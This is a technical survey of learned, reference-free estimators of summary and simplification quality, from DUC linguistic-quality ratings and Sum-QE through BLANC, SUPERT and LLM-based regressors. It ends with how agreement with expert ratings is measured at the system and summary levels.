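# Learned quality estimators for generated text without reference summaries: validation against expert ratings and transfer across evaluation years

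## What a reference-free estimator is and where its training ratings come from

A reference-free quality estimator is a model that scores the quality of a machine-generated text without comparing it with a reference summary, which a person wrote from the same material. Older automatic measures rely on that comparison. The estimator is trained on texts that people have already rated. These ratings usually come from an evaluation campaign, a shared task, typically held once a year, in which many systems process the same inputs and people rate the outputs.

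The estimator is a function f(y) of the generated text y, or f(x, y) if it also reads the source x. The training set consists of texts with human ratings s, and training adjusts f until its outputs are close to s. Whether the estimator needs x depends on the quality it is meant to predict. Judging whether a summary covers the main facts of 25 news articles requires looking at the articles, but a reader can usually tell from the summary alone that a "he" in the second sentence has no clear referent.

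Reference summaries take a long time to write, and often none exist. *Overview of DUC 2005* (Dang, 2005) reports that a person needed about five hours to write one 250-word summary for the 2005 summarization campaign of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When a system summarizes this morning's news, there is no reference, but an estimator could still warn the reader about a bad summary or pick the best of several candidates.

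### What ROUGE and the Pyramid method measure

ROUGE, which Lin (2004) presented, became the standard automatic measure for summaries. It counts overlapping strings of words. For ROUGE-N, the program lists every run of N consecutive words in the reference and computes the share that also occurs in the system's summary:

ROUGE-N = (matching N-word runs) / (all N-word runs in the reference)

The denominator comes from the reference, so the score measures recall, or how much of the reference's wording reappears in the generated text. One of Lin's examples shows how little this has to do with good writing. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", then "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score. Each contains three of the reference's four words and one of its three word pairs, although the second is ungrammatical and reverses who killed whom. Lin did expect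 matching longer runs of words to give some estimate of fluency.

The Pyramid method matches facts rather than strings, and people do the matching. Annotators read several references on the same topic, usually four, and list the facts in them. Each fact's weight is the number of references that contain it. Dang and Owczarzak (2008), in *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task*, give the example of a Russian submarine rescue. All four references mentioned that a mini-submarine was stuck underwater, so that fact weighed 4, while a fact from a single reference weighed 1. The candidate summary contained that fact and two facts of weight 1, for a total of 6. The references averaged eight facts each, so this total was divided by the combined weight of the eight heaviest facts, 18, for a score of 0.33. Sentence order and grammar do not affect the score as long as the annotator can recognise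 the facts.

Both methods therefore measure content recall, and ROUGE measured it fairly well for its time. Across the automatic systems of 2005, average ROUGE-2 scores had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings of content, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But ROUGE can miss differences in writing quality. In *Mind the Gap*, Conroy and Dang (2008) compared 15 systems from 2007 whose summaries ended in a complete sentence with 17 whose summaries broke off mid-sentence. On a five-point scale, human raters gave the first group an average of 3.88 for grammaticality and the second 3.24. The groups' average ROUGE-2 scores were 0.098 and 0.092, a difference well within chance. Even on content, raters still placed every system significantly below the human writers, although the best systems had by then matched them on ROUGE.

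### The DUC task and its sizes

Those ratings come from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), the summarization campaign that NIST ran from 2001 to 2007. Participation grew from 15 research groups to more than three dozen over its first six years, according to *DUC in context*. The main task stayed nearly the same from 2005 to 2007. Each system received one or more related questions and a cluster of news articles, and had to return a fluent answer of at most 250 words. One topic in 2006, for example, was theories about the causes and effects of global warming and the arguments against those theories. NIST cut off anything beyond the word limit and gave no bonus for shorter answers.

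| Year | Questions | Systems | System summaries | News sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 50 | 32 (31 participants, 1 baseline) | 1,600 | Los Angeles Times, Financial Times |
| 2006 | 50 | 35 (34 participants, 1 baseline) | 1,750 | Associated Press, New York Times, Xinhua |
| 2007 | 45 | 32 (30 participants, 2 baselines) | 1,440 | Associated Press, New York Times, Xinhua |

That makes 4,790 system summaries, each with its own ratings. The years differ slightly. The 2005 clusters held 25 to 50 articles, and the later ones held 25. The 2005 topics also stated whether the user wanted specifics or a general overview. Many systems ignored this instruction, and NIST dropped it the next year. Dang (2006) notes in *Overview of DUC 2006* that NIST mistakenly cut some summaries to under 250 words before assessors judged them, so five systems may have deserved better scores than they got. The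 ratings of those summaries apply to the shortened texts, which matters for training an estimator.

### The five questions and the people who answered them

NIST's assessors, the trained people who rated the summaries, answered five linguistic quality questions about each one. Earlier campaigns had used more. The 2004 list had seven questions, some of which overlapped so heavily that NIST merged them. The wording then stayed fixed for all three years:

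- Q1, grammaticality: the text is free of datelines, stray formatting, capitalization errors and sentences so plainly broken that they make it hard to read.
- Q2, non-redundancy: nothing repeats without need, whether a whole sentence, a fact, or a full name where a pronoun would do.
- Q3, referential clarity: a reader can easily tell whom or what each pronoun and noun phrase refers to, and what part that person or thing plays in the story.
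- Q4, focus: every sentence contains only information that relates to the rest of the summary.
- Q5, structure and coherence: the text builds from sentence to sentence into an organised account, and is more than "a heap of related information".

The scale ran from 1 (very poor) through 3 (barely acceptable) to 5 (very good). The questions were designed to be answered without comparing the summary to a reference or to the topic. They are therefore suitable targets for an estimator that reads only the output, because the assessor was also supposed to judge the summary as a piece of text.

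Ten assessors worked on each campaign, and one of them judged all the summaries for a given topic. That assessor had always written one of the topic's reference summaries and had usually devised the topic too. The assessor rated readability first, then content. For the content rating, human and machine summaries were mixed in random order without labels, and the assessor had to read them all before scoring any. Conroy and Dang found that assessors gave their own summaries higher content scores than their colleagues' summaries (4.88 against 4.61 in 2005). This bias inflates the human scores but does not affect the comparison among systems.

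A more serious limit for training is that each summary has only one person's answer to each question. To test how much the choice of assessor mattered, NIST had a second assessor rate the summaries for 20 topics from 2005, but only for content. The two sets of scores differed for individual summaries, but when averaged over the 20 topics they agreed well on the automatic systems, with a correlation of 0.82. An estimator trained on single summaries learns from the individual scores, which are noisier than the averages.

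### Responsiveness, a separate rating for content

The content rating was called responsiveness, and its definition changed over time. Before 2005 it covered both information and readability. In 2005 NIST narrowed it to the amount of information that helped answer the question, and bad writing was to count only where it obscured that information. Assessors also had to use each of the five scores at least once per topic, which made the score a rough ranking within the topic, so raw scores could not be added across topics. Assessors disliked sorting so many summaries this way, and from 2006 they used the same absolute scale as for the linguistic questions.

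In 2006 NIST added a second rating, overall responsiveness, which combined content and readability. Assessors gave it last, as a "gut" reaction, without access to their earlier scores. Many found it easier to ask themselves how much they would pay for the summary. One system's summary for the global warming topic got a 3 for content and a 5 overall, apparently because it read so well.

Dang (2007) then fitted a linear regression to see how much each quality contributed to the overall score. *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007* reports rounded weights of 0.65 for content, 0.20 for structure and coherence, and 0.07 or less for each of the other four qualities. The pooled model accounted for about 59% of the variation, and the weights differed widely between assessors. One assessor's weights were 0.70 for content and 0.10 for structure, while another's were 0.20 and 0.53. An estimator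 of "overall quality" would have had to average over people who meant different things by it, which is a good reason to predict the five qualities separately.

There is some evidence that the content rating drifted as well. Across systems, its correlation with grammaticality was −0.05 in 2005, 0.33 in 2006 and 0.60 in 2007. NIST had no time to collect the overall rating in 2007, and Conroy and Dang suspected that assessors, with only one responsiveness score to give, let writing quality influence it. This is a hypothesis, since the systems also changed over those years. If it is right, a model trained on responsiveness ratings from one year and tested on those from another would be tested against a slightly different measure with the same name.

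A system's content ranking was a poor guide to its readability, so optimising for content did not ensure readable text. NIST's 2006 baseline, which returned the opening of the most recent article, ranked second to last of the 35 systems for content but first for referential clarity, focus and structure. It scored 4.22 for structure, against 3.28 for the runner-up. *Automatic Evaluation of Linguistic Quality in Multi-Document Summarization* (Pitler, Louis and Nenkova, 2010) found no significant positive correlation in the 2006 data between systems' content rankings and their rankings on any of the five qualities. For non-redundancy, the correlation was significantly negative, at −0.40.

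### Why nearly all the systems copied sentences

The way the competing systems worked helps explain the baseline's success. Most were extractive, meaning they copied sentences from the source articles. Abstractive systems, which write new sentences, were rare. The typical DUC entry treated the task as a search problem. It ranked sentences by their relevance to the question, took the best ones while avoiding repetition, and stopped at 250 words. Some systems trimmed parentheses and relative clauses, but most did not try to reword anything. To improve readability, they usually ordered the sentences by the date of the article and their position in it.

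*Automatic text summarization* (Aries, Zegour and Hidouci, 2019) explains that extraction dominated because it was simple and journalists' sentences are already grammatical, while abstractive systems were hard to design because they depended heavily on linguistic techniques. Language models that write fluent prose by default did not exist in 2005.

The copying clearly affected the ratings. Systems generally did well on grammaticality and non-redundancy, but their average for structure and coherence was only 2.18 in 2005 and 2.42 in 2007. A sentence that begins "But he also warned" makes sense in its article but is unclear in a summary that omits the sentence before it. Pitler and colleagues cite a manual analysis of automatic summaries in which unresolvable references and unclear links between sentences accounted for more than 30% of the revisions an editor had to make.

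One participant in 2005 avoided this by picking a single representative article and extracting sentences in their original order. It ranked second only to the baseline on referential clarity, focus and structure. So in these data, assessors tended to find text readable when it was copied in order from one source. An estimator could learn this pattern, along with the typical faults of cut-and-paste summaries, without learning much about the faults of newly written text.

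### The end of the five ratings, and a name from translation

The last such ratings date from 2007. In 2008 NIST moved summarization into a new series, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which Dang and Owczarzak (2009) called a direct continuation of DUC in their overview of its first summarization task. Whether to keep the five questions was still undecided when the move was announced; a planning slide in Dang's *Major DUC Migration in 2008* (2007) reads "5 linguistic qualities again?" TAC 2008 assessors instead gave one score for overall readability, under a single question that listed fluency, structure, grammaticality, non-redundancy, referential clarity, focus and coherence.

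Workload was probably part of the reason TAC 2008 used one readability score instead of five linguistic questions. Each system produced two 100-word summaries on each of 48 topics, and assessors rated 57 submitted runs plus a baseline. That came to 5,568 system summaries, nearly four times as many as in 2007, and five questions about each would have required almost 28,000 linguistic ratings. NIST had also concluded from the 2005 to 2007 data that overall responsiveness, which includes the quality of the writing, was a reliable and stable measure. One readability score may well have been enough to rank systems, but it is a poorer label for training an estimator because it does not distinguish faults in grammar from faults in sentence order.

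Summarization researchers took the term "quality estimation" (QE) from machine translation, where it means predicting the quality of a translation when it is produced, without a human translation to compare it with. Post-editing, in which a translator corrects the machine's output, gave that field a convenient source of training data. The amount of correction shows how bad the output was, so work that was needed anyway also produces the labels. Xenouleas, Malakasiotis and colleagues (2019) brought the term to summarization in *SUM-QE*. No post-edited data existed there, so they trained their estimator on the DUC assessors' answers to the five questions, which were by then 12 to 14 years old.

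## How an estimator is built

An estimator needs a numerical description of the text and a rule that turns the description into a score. Nine years before Sum-QE, Pitler and colleagues designed the description by hand and used machine learning only for the rule. Sum-QE replaced the hand-designed description with the internal vectors of a neural network. Most later estimators have the same structure but differ in the network's input and the source of its training labels.

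### Hand-made features and a ranker

Pitler and colleagues computed nine classes of features for each summary. Four proved the most useful:

- Language models, which in 2010 were tables of word-sequence frequencies. Theirs came from over 900 million words of the New York Times. The features are the lowest, highest and average log probability of the summary's sentences, and the log probability of the whole text. A very low minimum suggests that at least one sentence is broken.
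- Sentence fluency, a set of 38 measurements from an automatic parse, such as sentence length, the number of fragments and the average length of each type of phrase.
- Entity coherence. A program draws up a grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing. Each cell records whether that entity is the subject, the object, in some other role or absent. The features are the shares of each transition between neighbouring rows, such as subject to subject or subject to absent.
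- Continuity between sentences, which combines three kinds of evidence.

The other five classes covered, for example, how fully a summary introduces people at first mention and how many pronouns and connectives it contains.

The simplest part of the continuity class is word overlap. It represents neighbouring sentences as vectors of word counts, v₁ and v₂, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

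cos θ = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

The cosine is 0 if the sentences share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Some overlap suggests a continuing topic, while a value near 1 suggests repetition. Another part of the class uses a program that looks for the noun each pronoun refers to. The remaining part uses the source articles. When a summary sentence contains a pronoun or opens with a word like "but", the feature records whether the sentence before it in the summary also preceded it in the article. This detects the "But he also warned" problem directly, though only in summaries made of copied sentences.

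For structure and coherence, the full class correctly ordered 70.4% of pairs of summaries on the same topic, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing only word overlap lowered this to 60.7%, and removing only the comparison with the source lowered it to 63.5%. Removing only the pronoun program made no real difference (70.6%). Such programs are trained on text written by people, so they may make too many mistakes on machine summaries to help.

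To turn features into a score, Pitler and colleagues used a ranking support vector machine (SVM). It gives a summary y the score f(y) = w · φ(y), where φ(y) is the list of feature values and w is a list of weights. Training does not try to reproduce the ratings. It uses pairs in which one summary, y⁺, has a higher rating than another, y⁻, and looks for weights that put as few pairs as possible in the wrong order. Minimising that count directly is too hard computationally, so the SVM solves a substitute problem:

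minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ, subject to f(y⁺) − f(y⁻) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for every pair

Each pair has a penalty ξ, which is zero if the better summary scores at least 1 higher than the other and exceeds 1 if the order is wrong. The constant C sets how much these penalties count relative to keeping the weights small.

Comparing pairs of summaries on the same topic suits the DUC data because one assessor rated all the summaries for each topic. A strict assessor lowers both ratings in a pair but does not change their order. However, the resulting scores have no fixed scale, so a developer can use them to tell which of two summaries reads better, but not whether either is acceptable.

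A meta-ranker then combined the nine classes. Pitler and colleagues set aside one of the 50 topics from 2006, trained a ranker for each class on the other 49, and scored the summaries for the missing topic. They repeated this for every topic, so each 2006 summary had nine scores from rankers that had not been trained on its topic. These scores became the meta-ranker's features. Without setting topics aside, the class that overfit the training data most would have looked the most reliable. On the 2007 summaries, the meta-ranker beat every single class at ordering summaries of the same topic, but it beat them all at ordering whole systems only for grammaticality.

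### Sum-QE and its three variants

Xenouleas and colleagues replaced the feature list with BERT, a neural network that had already learned about English from a large body of text, by filling in hidden words and predicting whether one sentence follows another. Sum-QE splits the summary into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a vector. BERT's layers update every vector in the light of the others and produce one vector, h, for the whole summary. A linear layer then computes the score:

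S = Wh + b

W contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. During fine-tuning, the training program compares S with the assessor's rating and adjusts W, b and all of BERT's own weights to reduce the error. The description of the text therefore adapts to the quality being predicted. Unlike the SVM's output, S is on the assessors' scale from 1 to 5.

BERT's pre-training was probably a large part of the benefit. Xenouleas and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on the same ratings. Its vectors for single words were pre-trained, but the layers that combine them were not, and its scores agreed much less closely with the assessors' ratings.

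There are five qualities to predict, and Xenouleas and colleagues tried three ways of doing it. For quality i, from 1 to 5:

- Five separate models, each with its own BERT: Sᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ + bᵢ
- One BERT and one regressor with five outputs: Sᵢ = (Wh + b)[i], the ith entry of the result
- One BERT and five regressors: Sᵢ = Wᵢh + bᵢ

The two designs with a shared BERT are mathematically equivalent, in that each can produce any scores the other can. The single regressor's W is a matrix with five rows, and its ith output uses only the ith row. Stacking the weights W₁ to W₅ of the five separate regressors produces such a matrix.

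In practice their results differed, sometimes by a lot. For focus in 2005, the correlation between the systems' average scores and their average human ratings was 0.66 with one regressor and 0.79 with five. For non-redundancy in 2006, it was 0.79 with one and 0.63 with five. Xenouleas and colleagues point to how their code combines the errors on the five qualities, and to the randomness of training. Adding up five errors instead of averaging them, for example, makes the same mistakes count five times as much in each update. New layers also start from random weights, so two runs rarely end with the same weights.

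In the published code, nlpaueb's *SumQE*, training stops early, when performance on held-out data no longer improves. For the shared designs, the programmers applied this rule to one quality at a time. The repository therefore offers five versions of each shared model for every test year, so sharing BERT did not reduce the number of models.

Since equivalent models differed by 0.13 to 0.16, other gaps of that size are weak evidence about design. This includes the finding that the shared versions usually did better than five separate models. The same may be true of a comparison in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues, 2026), for which crowd workers rated 91 German summaries and 106 translations on four qualities, each from 0 to 6. On the summaries, the root-mean-square error was 0.84 for one regressor with four outputs,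 0.96 for separate models, and 1.01 for a shared network with four regressors. On the translations, separate models did best. Pham and colleagues suspect that the four-regressor design needed more data to learn how the qualities interact. But four linear regressors on a shared vector can express only what one regressor with four outputs can, so a difference in training, or chance, seems a likelier cause.

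The same experiments suggest that hand-made features are still useful when there are few rated texts. A linear regression on 20 features, selected from 121 measures of readability, vocabulary and grammar, had an error of 0.89 on the summaries, close to the best fine-tuned network's 0.84. Combining the features with the network's vector reduced the error to 0.83. But when Pham and colleagues predicted overall quality for texts written by large language models, the combination improved predictions for summaries and worsened them for translations.

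Sum-QE reads only the summary, so it cannot judge faithfulness (whether the summary's statements agree with the source) or coverage (whether the summary includes the main points). For example, if a summary reports that a submarine's crew died, Sum-QE gives it the same score whether the source articles report that the crew died or was rescued. The five DUC questions did not require judging faithfulness or coverage. Adding the source would also have been difficult, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, far too few for a DUC topic's articles.

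### Adding the source text

Text simplification rewrites a passage in easier words. Systems often work on one sentence at a time, so the source fits easily within BERT's input limit. *Simple-QE* (Kriz, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2020) adapts Sum-QE to this task to predict fluency, adequacy (how well the output preserves the meaning) and complexity (how much simpler it is than the original). Adequacy and complexity can only be judged against the source.

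Their data came from Newsela, a collection of news articles that editors have rewritten at several reading levels. Six simplification systems had each processed the same 200 sentences, and annotators had rated the 1,200 outputs on five-point scales. Simple-QE passes the original sentence and the output through BERT separately, joins the two vectors and feeds them to a linear layer. Kriz and colleagues also trained Sum-QE on the same ratings, without the source. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other nine. The figures are correlations with the human ratings of individual outputs:

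| Estimator | Fluency | Adequacy | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARI, which compares with a human simplification | 0.133 | 0.207 | 0.013 |
| Similarity of BERT vectors, no training on ratings | 0.278 | 0.533 | 0.085 |
| Sum-QE, three separate models | 0.619 | 0.489 | 0.388 |
| Sum-QE, one regressor | 0.632 | 0.541 | 0.407 |
| Sum-QE, three regressors | 0.638 | 0.518 | 0.418 |
| Simple-QE, three separate models | 0.635 | 0.549 | 0.436 |
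| Simple-QE, one regressor | 0.643 | 0.630 | 0.433 |
| Simple-QE, three regressors | 0.648 | 0.612 | 0.464 |

As expected, the source hardly mattered for fluency. It helped a little with complexity and more with adequacy. Extra features such as sentence length and parse tree depth did not improve results overall and lowered the correlation for adequacy from 0.612 to about 0.54.

The gain in adequacy looks like the work of a model that checks the output against the original, but the architecture, as Kriz and colleagues describe it, cannot do that. With separate vectors for the source x and the output y, the linear layer computes

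S = Wₓhₓ + Wᵧhᵧ + b

The term Wₓhₓ depends only on the source sentence, so it shifts the scores of all six systems' outputs equally and does not affect which scores highest. For example, it can lower all six scores for a long sentence, which is harder to simplify without losing something. This can raise a correlation calculated over all 1,200 outputs, even though the term does not compare meanings. The similarity measure in the second row compares the two vectors, and it came close to the best source-free model for adequacy without any training on ratings.

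The cross-validation was also a fairly easy test. Kriz and colleagues do not mention keeping all the outputs of one system, or all the versions of one sentence, in the same part of the data. If they divided the outputs at random, every system in the test data was also in the training data.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers predicted the reading level of texts written by people. Each model read a single text, with the editors' levels, from 0 to 4, as labels. On 370,376 Newsela sentences, the fine-tuned model reached a correlation of 0.726, against 0.548 for sentence length alone. For whole articles, the researchers split the text into pieces short enough for BERT and averaged the predictions, giving longer pieces more weight. The correlation rose to 0.964, but average sentence length alone reached 0.907, so much of this success could come from that simple property.

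Kriz and colleagues then applied the complexity model to Wikipedia articles that exist in both the standard and the Simple English editions. The correlation was 0.729, which they took as a sign that the model works in other domains, though less well. However, the labels changed along with the texts, so the fall from 0.964 to 0.729 does not measure how much accuracy the model lost on unfamiliar text. Newsela has graded levels, while the Wikipedia articles were labelled 1 for the standard edition and 0 for the simple one. Two-valued labels can lower a correlation by themselves. If difficulty followed a bell curve and the labels divided it exactly in the middle, a perfect measure of difficulty would correlate with them at only about 0.80. The edition is also a rough label, since some standard articles are easy to read.

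Later work on simplification kept the source text as an input. Huang and Kochmar (2024), in *REFeREE*, trained an estimator in three stages, with pretraining on synthetic examples that they could generate in any quantity. Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent (2024), in *Evaluating Document Simplification*, argued for scoring simplicity and meaning preservation separately, because the two often conflict. A system that changes almost nothing preserves the meaning, and a single combined score can hide its failure to simplify. When they scored existing systems on each quality separately, few did well on both.

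### Estimators trained without ratings

Human ratings are expensive, and they come from particular people judging particular texts. Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020) objected to estimators like Sum-QE on these grounds in *Fill in the BLANC*. They argued that even a model that agreed closely with its annotators would be only as objective as those people's ratings of those documents, and might fail elsewhere. Gao, Zhao and Eger (2020) reported such a failure in *SUPERT*. They tested an earlier estimator trained on 2,500 human ratings of summaries of single news articles, and its correlation with human Pyramid scores was 0.02 on the multi-article summaries of TAC 2008.

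BLANC, Vasilyev and colleagues' alternative, measures how much a summary helps a language model with the source document. The program goes through the document sentence by sentence and hides every sixth word, skipping words shorter than four letters. It shifts the starting point until it has covered all the longer words. BERT guesses each hidden word twice, once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a meaningless row of full stops of the same length. The score is

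BLANC = (words guessed only with the summary − words guessed only with the full stops) / all hidden words

If BERT correctly guesses 15 out of 100 words only when given the summary, and 5 others only when given the full stops, the score is 0.10. Scores typically lie between 0 and 0.3. A variant called BLANC-tune briefly fine-tunes BERT on the summary and then compares its guesses with those of the original BERT.

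BLANC uses the source document and requires neither ratings nor references. On 555 summaries of news articles, it agreed with the average human score about as well as the weaker human annotators did. Its main weakness is its dependence on length. On these data, BLANC's correlation with the ratio of summary length to document length was 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the human scores. A developer could therefore raise a system's BLANC score by making its summaries longer. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest dividing the score by the length ratio when length should not count.

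SUPERT builds a substitute for the missing reference from the first 10 or 15 sentences of each source article, because journalists usually put the main facts first. It then measures how closely the summary's words match the words of those sentences in meaning, using vectors from a version of BERT designed for comparing sentences. One word can match several related words, so a paraphrase still gets credit. On TAC 2008, the correlation with Pyramid scores was 0.49 with ten opening sentences per article, 0.16 with ten random sentences, and 0.47 with the full articles. More elaborate methods of finding important sentences did not improve on using the opening ones. SUPERT was a clear advance on earlier measures without references, but ROUGE-1, which had four human references per topic, reached 0.75. SUPERT also measures only relevance, so a summary that put the right sentences in a confusing order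 would lose little of its score.

Bao, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *SueNes*, trained a model on artificial labels, which they made by deleting, inserting or replacing words or sentences in human summaries and labelling each damaged version with the share that remained intact. A summary that had lost 30% of its words was labelled 0.7. BERT received the document and summary together as one sequence, so its layers, unlike Simple-QE's, could relate the words of one to the words of the other. The combined sequence still had to fit into 512 tokens. The method requires human summaries for training, but not for scoring new texts.

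The type of damage determined what the model measured. Deleting whole sentences removes information but leaves the grammar intact, and it produced the best estimator of content. Deleting single words breaks the grammar and produced the best estimator of linguistic quality. Bao and colleagues trained on US bills, scientific papers and patents, then tested on news. They compared several methods on the TAC 2010 summaries, using rank correlations with human scores for individual summaries:

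| Method | Content | Linguistic quality |
|---|---|---|
| BLANC-tune | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| SUPERT | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| SueNes, range over three training sets | 0.41 to 0.49 | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| ROUGE-2, with human references | 0.64 | 0.35 |

For content, SueNes did no better than SUPERT overall, and ROUGE-2, which uses references, was well ahead of both. For linguistic quality, SueNes beat all the others, including ROUGE-2. These figures slightly overstate SueNes's performance, because Bao and colleagues reported results only for the type of damage that worked best on the test sets. On another set, of summaries that systems had copied from the source, the correlation for content never exceeded 0.13.

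Estimators of this kind can learn from almost unlimited text, and they do not depend on the judgments of one campaign's assessors. But their designers must define quality in advance, and none of these definitions closely matches the five DUC questions. Random deletions do not resemble the faults of extractive summaries, which mostly lie between sentences. Bao and colleagues thought shuffling sentences during training might help with coherence. They had ruled out training on ratings because the rated collections they considered covered no more than 100 articles or groups of articles. Sum-QE had about that many topics in each training set, so the small size of rated collections may matter less for linguistic quality than they thought.

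### Fine-tuning a large language model to output a score

Estimators today are usually built on a much larger model than BERT. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), for instance, describes moving Google's translation estimator to Gemma 3, a large language model, and training it on examples with the source, a reference or both. Such models normally produce text, so a developer must choose how to get a number from them. Su and Lease (2026) distinguish three main approaches in *RELISH*.

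The most direct way to build an estimator is to have the model write the score as text. Fine-tuning then rewards the model for producing the right digits, regardless of how close a wrong number is. If the correct score is 1.0, answers of 0.9 and 0.1 are treated as equally wrong.

Another approach uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score s and takes their average:

ŷ = Σ s · p(s | x)

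If the model gives probabilities of 0.5 to "3", 0.4 to "4" and 0.1 to "5", the estimate is the probability-weighted average of these scores, 3.6. RAFT fine-tunes the model to minimise the squared difference between this estimate and the human rating, which penalises large errors more than near misses.

The remaining approach attaches a regressor to the model's internal vectors, as Sum-QE did with BERT. Su and Lease argue that this often works badly because developers average the vectors of all the tokens, so a fault in one place is lost. Their version, RELISH, starts with a vector r and updates it three times, each time with information relevant to the score from across the token vectors. The last step is again a linear layer, w · r + b. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts fewer than four million added weights, equal to at most 0.04% of the model's size.

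Su and Lease compared the approaches with four language models on six datasets, three of which contained human ratings of translations. The average correlations were:

| Method | Fine-tunes the language model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Score written as text | no | 0.55 |
| Score written as text | yes | 0.57 |
| Linear regressor | no | 0.44 |
| Linear regressor | yes | 0.45 |
| Average over possible scores | no | 0.56 |
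| RAFT | yes | 0.66 |
| RELISH | no | 0.73 |

The method for extracting a score from a language model clearly matters, since the same models gave correlations from 0.44 to 0.73 with different methods. The best method also depends on the amount of data: RAFT did best with fewer than 256 rated examples, while RELISH gained more from sets larger than about 512. Each test used texts from the same dataset as the training examples, so the ranking of methods might change on a later year's data.

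Some methods also train the model to write out its reasoning before it gives a score. *TRACT* (2025) combines the usual training on written explanations with RAFT's squared error on the score. *REAL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to let the model try different lines of reasoning.

A large model's internal vectors can contain more information about quality than the score it gives. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) prompted two models of about 27 billion parameters to rate 1,600 expert-rated news summaries. They saved the vector from a late layer just before each model gave its score, and trained a simple regression on 1,280 of these vectors to predict the expert ratings. They then measured agreement with the experts on the other 320 summaries, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gemma 3's own scores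 reached 0.50 for coherence and −0.42 for fluency, while the regression reached 0.68 and 0.58. The prompt may partly explain Gemma's low agreement on fluency, because it asked for text without formatting errors and all the summaries were in lower case. For consistency with the source, Gemma's own scores agreed better with the experts than the regression did, at 0.64 against 0.56.

The regression had an advantage over the models' own scores because it was trained on expert ratings. Haldar and colleagues therefore also fitted a regression to the models' score output, which closed only part of the gap. A more serious concern is that the same 16 summarization systems appeared in both the training and the test data. Differences between systems accounted for up to 31% of the variation in the expert ratings, so a regression could gain accuracy by identifying which system wrote a summary. Haldar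 and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the main explanation, because simple statistics of the text predicted the ratings poorly and the best predictors differed from one quality to another. They did not test the regression on a system missing from the training data.

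## How agreement with expert assessors is measured

Developers validate an estimator by comparing its scores with assessors' ratings of the same texts. The result depends heavily on the formula used to measure agreement and on whether they compare single summaries or averages for whole systems. It also depends on who gave the ratings.

### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Suppose n texts have estimator scores x₁ to xₙ and human ratings z₁ to zₙ, with averages x̄ and z̄. Pearson's correlation is

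r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(zᵢ − z̄) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²)

The Pearson correlation r is 1 if all the points (xᵢ, zᵢ) lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. Adding 2 to every score, or halving every score, leaves r unchanged, so an estimator can reach r = 1 even if all its scores are wrong. A few extreme values can also change r a lot.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties and dᵢ is the difference between a text's two ranks,

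ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Extreme values affect Spearman's ρ less than Pearson's r, but ρ does not depend on whether neighbours in the ranking are 0.01 or 2 points apart. The choice between r and ρ can reverse a result. Xenouleas and colleagues used BERT, without training it on ratings, to estimate the probability that each sentence follows the one before, and tried to predict focus from these probabilities. For the 32 systems of 2005, ρ was 0.46 and r was −0.11, probably because their formula turns low probabilities into very large numbers, so a few systems dominated r.

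Kendall's τ uses pairs. If the estimator and the assessors put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D)

In that case τ equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so 90% accuracy corresponds to τ = 0.80 and guessing corresponds to τ = 0. Each pair counts equally, so reversing two neighbours in the ranking lowers τ by the same amount whether they are close in quality or far apart.

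Pitler and colleagues excluded every pair of summaries that the assessor had rated equally. The 45 topics and 32 systems of 2007 give 22,320 pairs of summaries on the same topic. Excluding ties left 13,000 to 16,000 of them, depending on the question. Their ranker was therefore not penalized for giving very different scores to two summaries that the assessor considered equally good.

None of these measures shows whether scores are at the right level, which matters if users see them or a developer sets a minimum. Simple percentage agreement does depend on the level, but it can mislead when one rating is very common. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters who each choose the same one of two labels 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed 90% is slightly worse than chance. Krippendorff's α corrects for this:

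α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The two kinds of measure can give opposite results. When Haldar and colleagues had Gemma 3 rate the fluency of 1,600 news summaries, τ with the expert ratings was 0.25, so Gemma ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did. But α was −0.38, because Gemma's scores were usually too low. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma matched the median on only 13%.

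### System-level and summary-level agreement

For system-level agreement, a researcher averages each system's scores over all topics, does the same with the human ratings, and correlates the two lists of averages. For summary-level agreement, the researcher correlates the scores and ratings of individual summaries, either by pooling all the summaries or by computing a correlation within each topic and averaging the results.

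In the following invented example, four systems each summarize three topics. Each cell gives the assessor's rating and then the estimator's score.

| System | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4.33, 4.33 |
| B | 4, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 4 | 4.00, 4.00 |
| C | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| D | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 2.67, 2.67 |

Agreement is perfect at the system level, where r, ρ and τ are all 1. At the summary level, agreement is close to chance. Across the 12 summaries, r is 0.07, and within topics the estimator orders 10 of 18 pairs correctly (56%).

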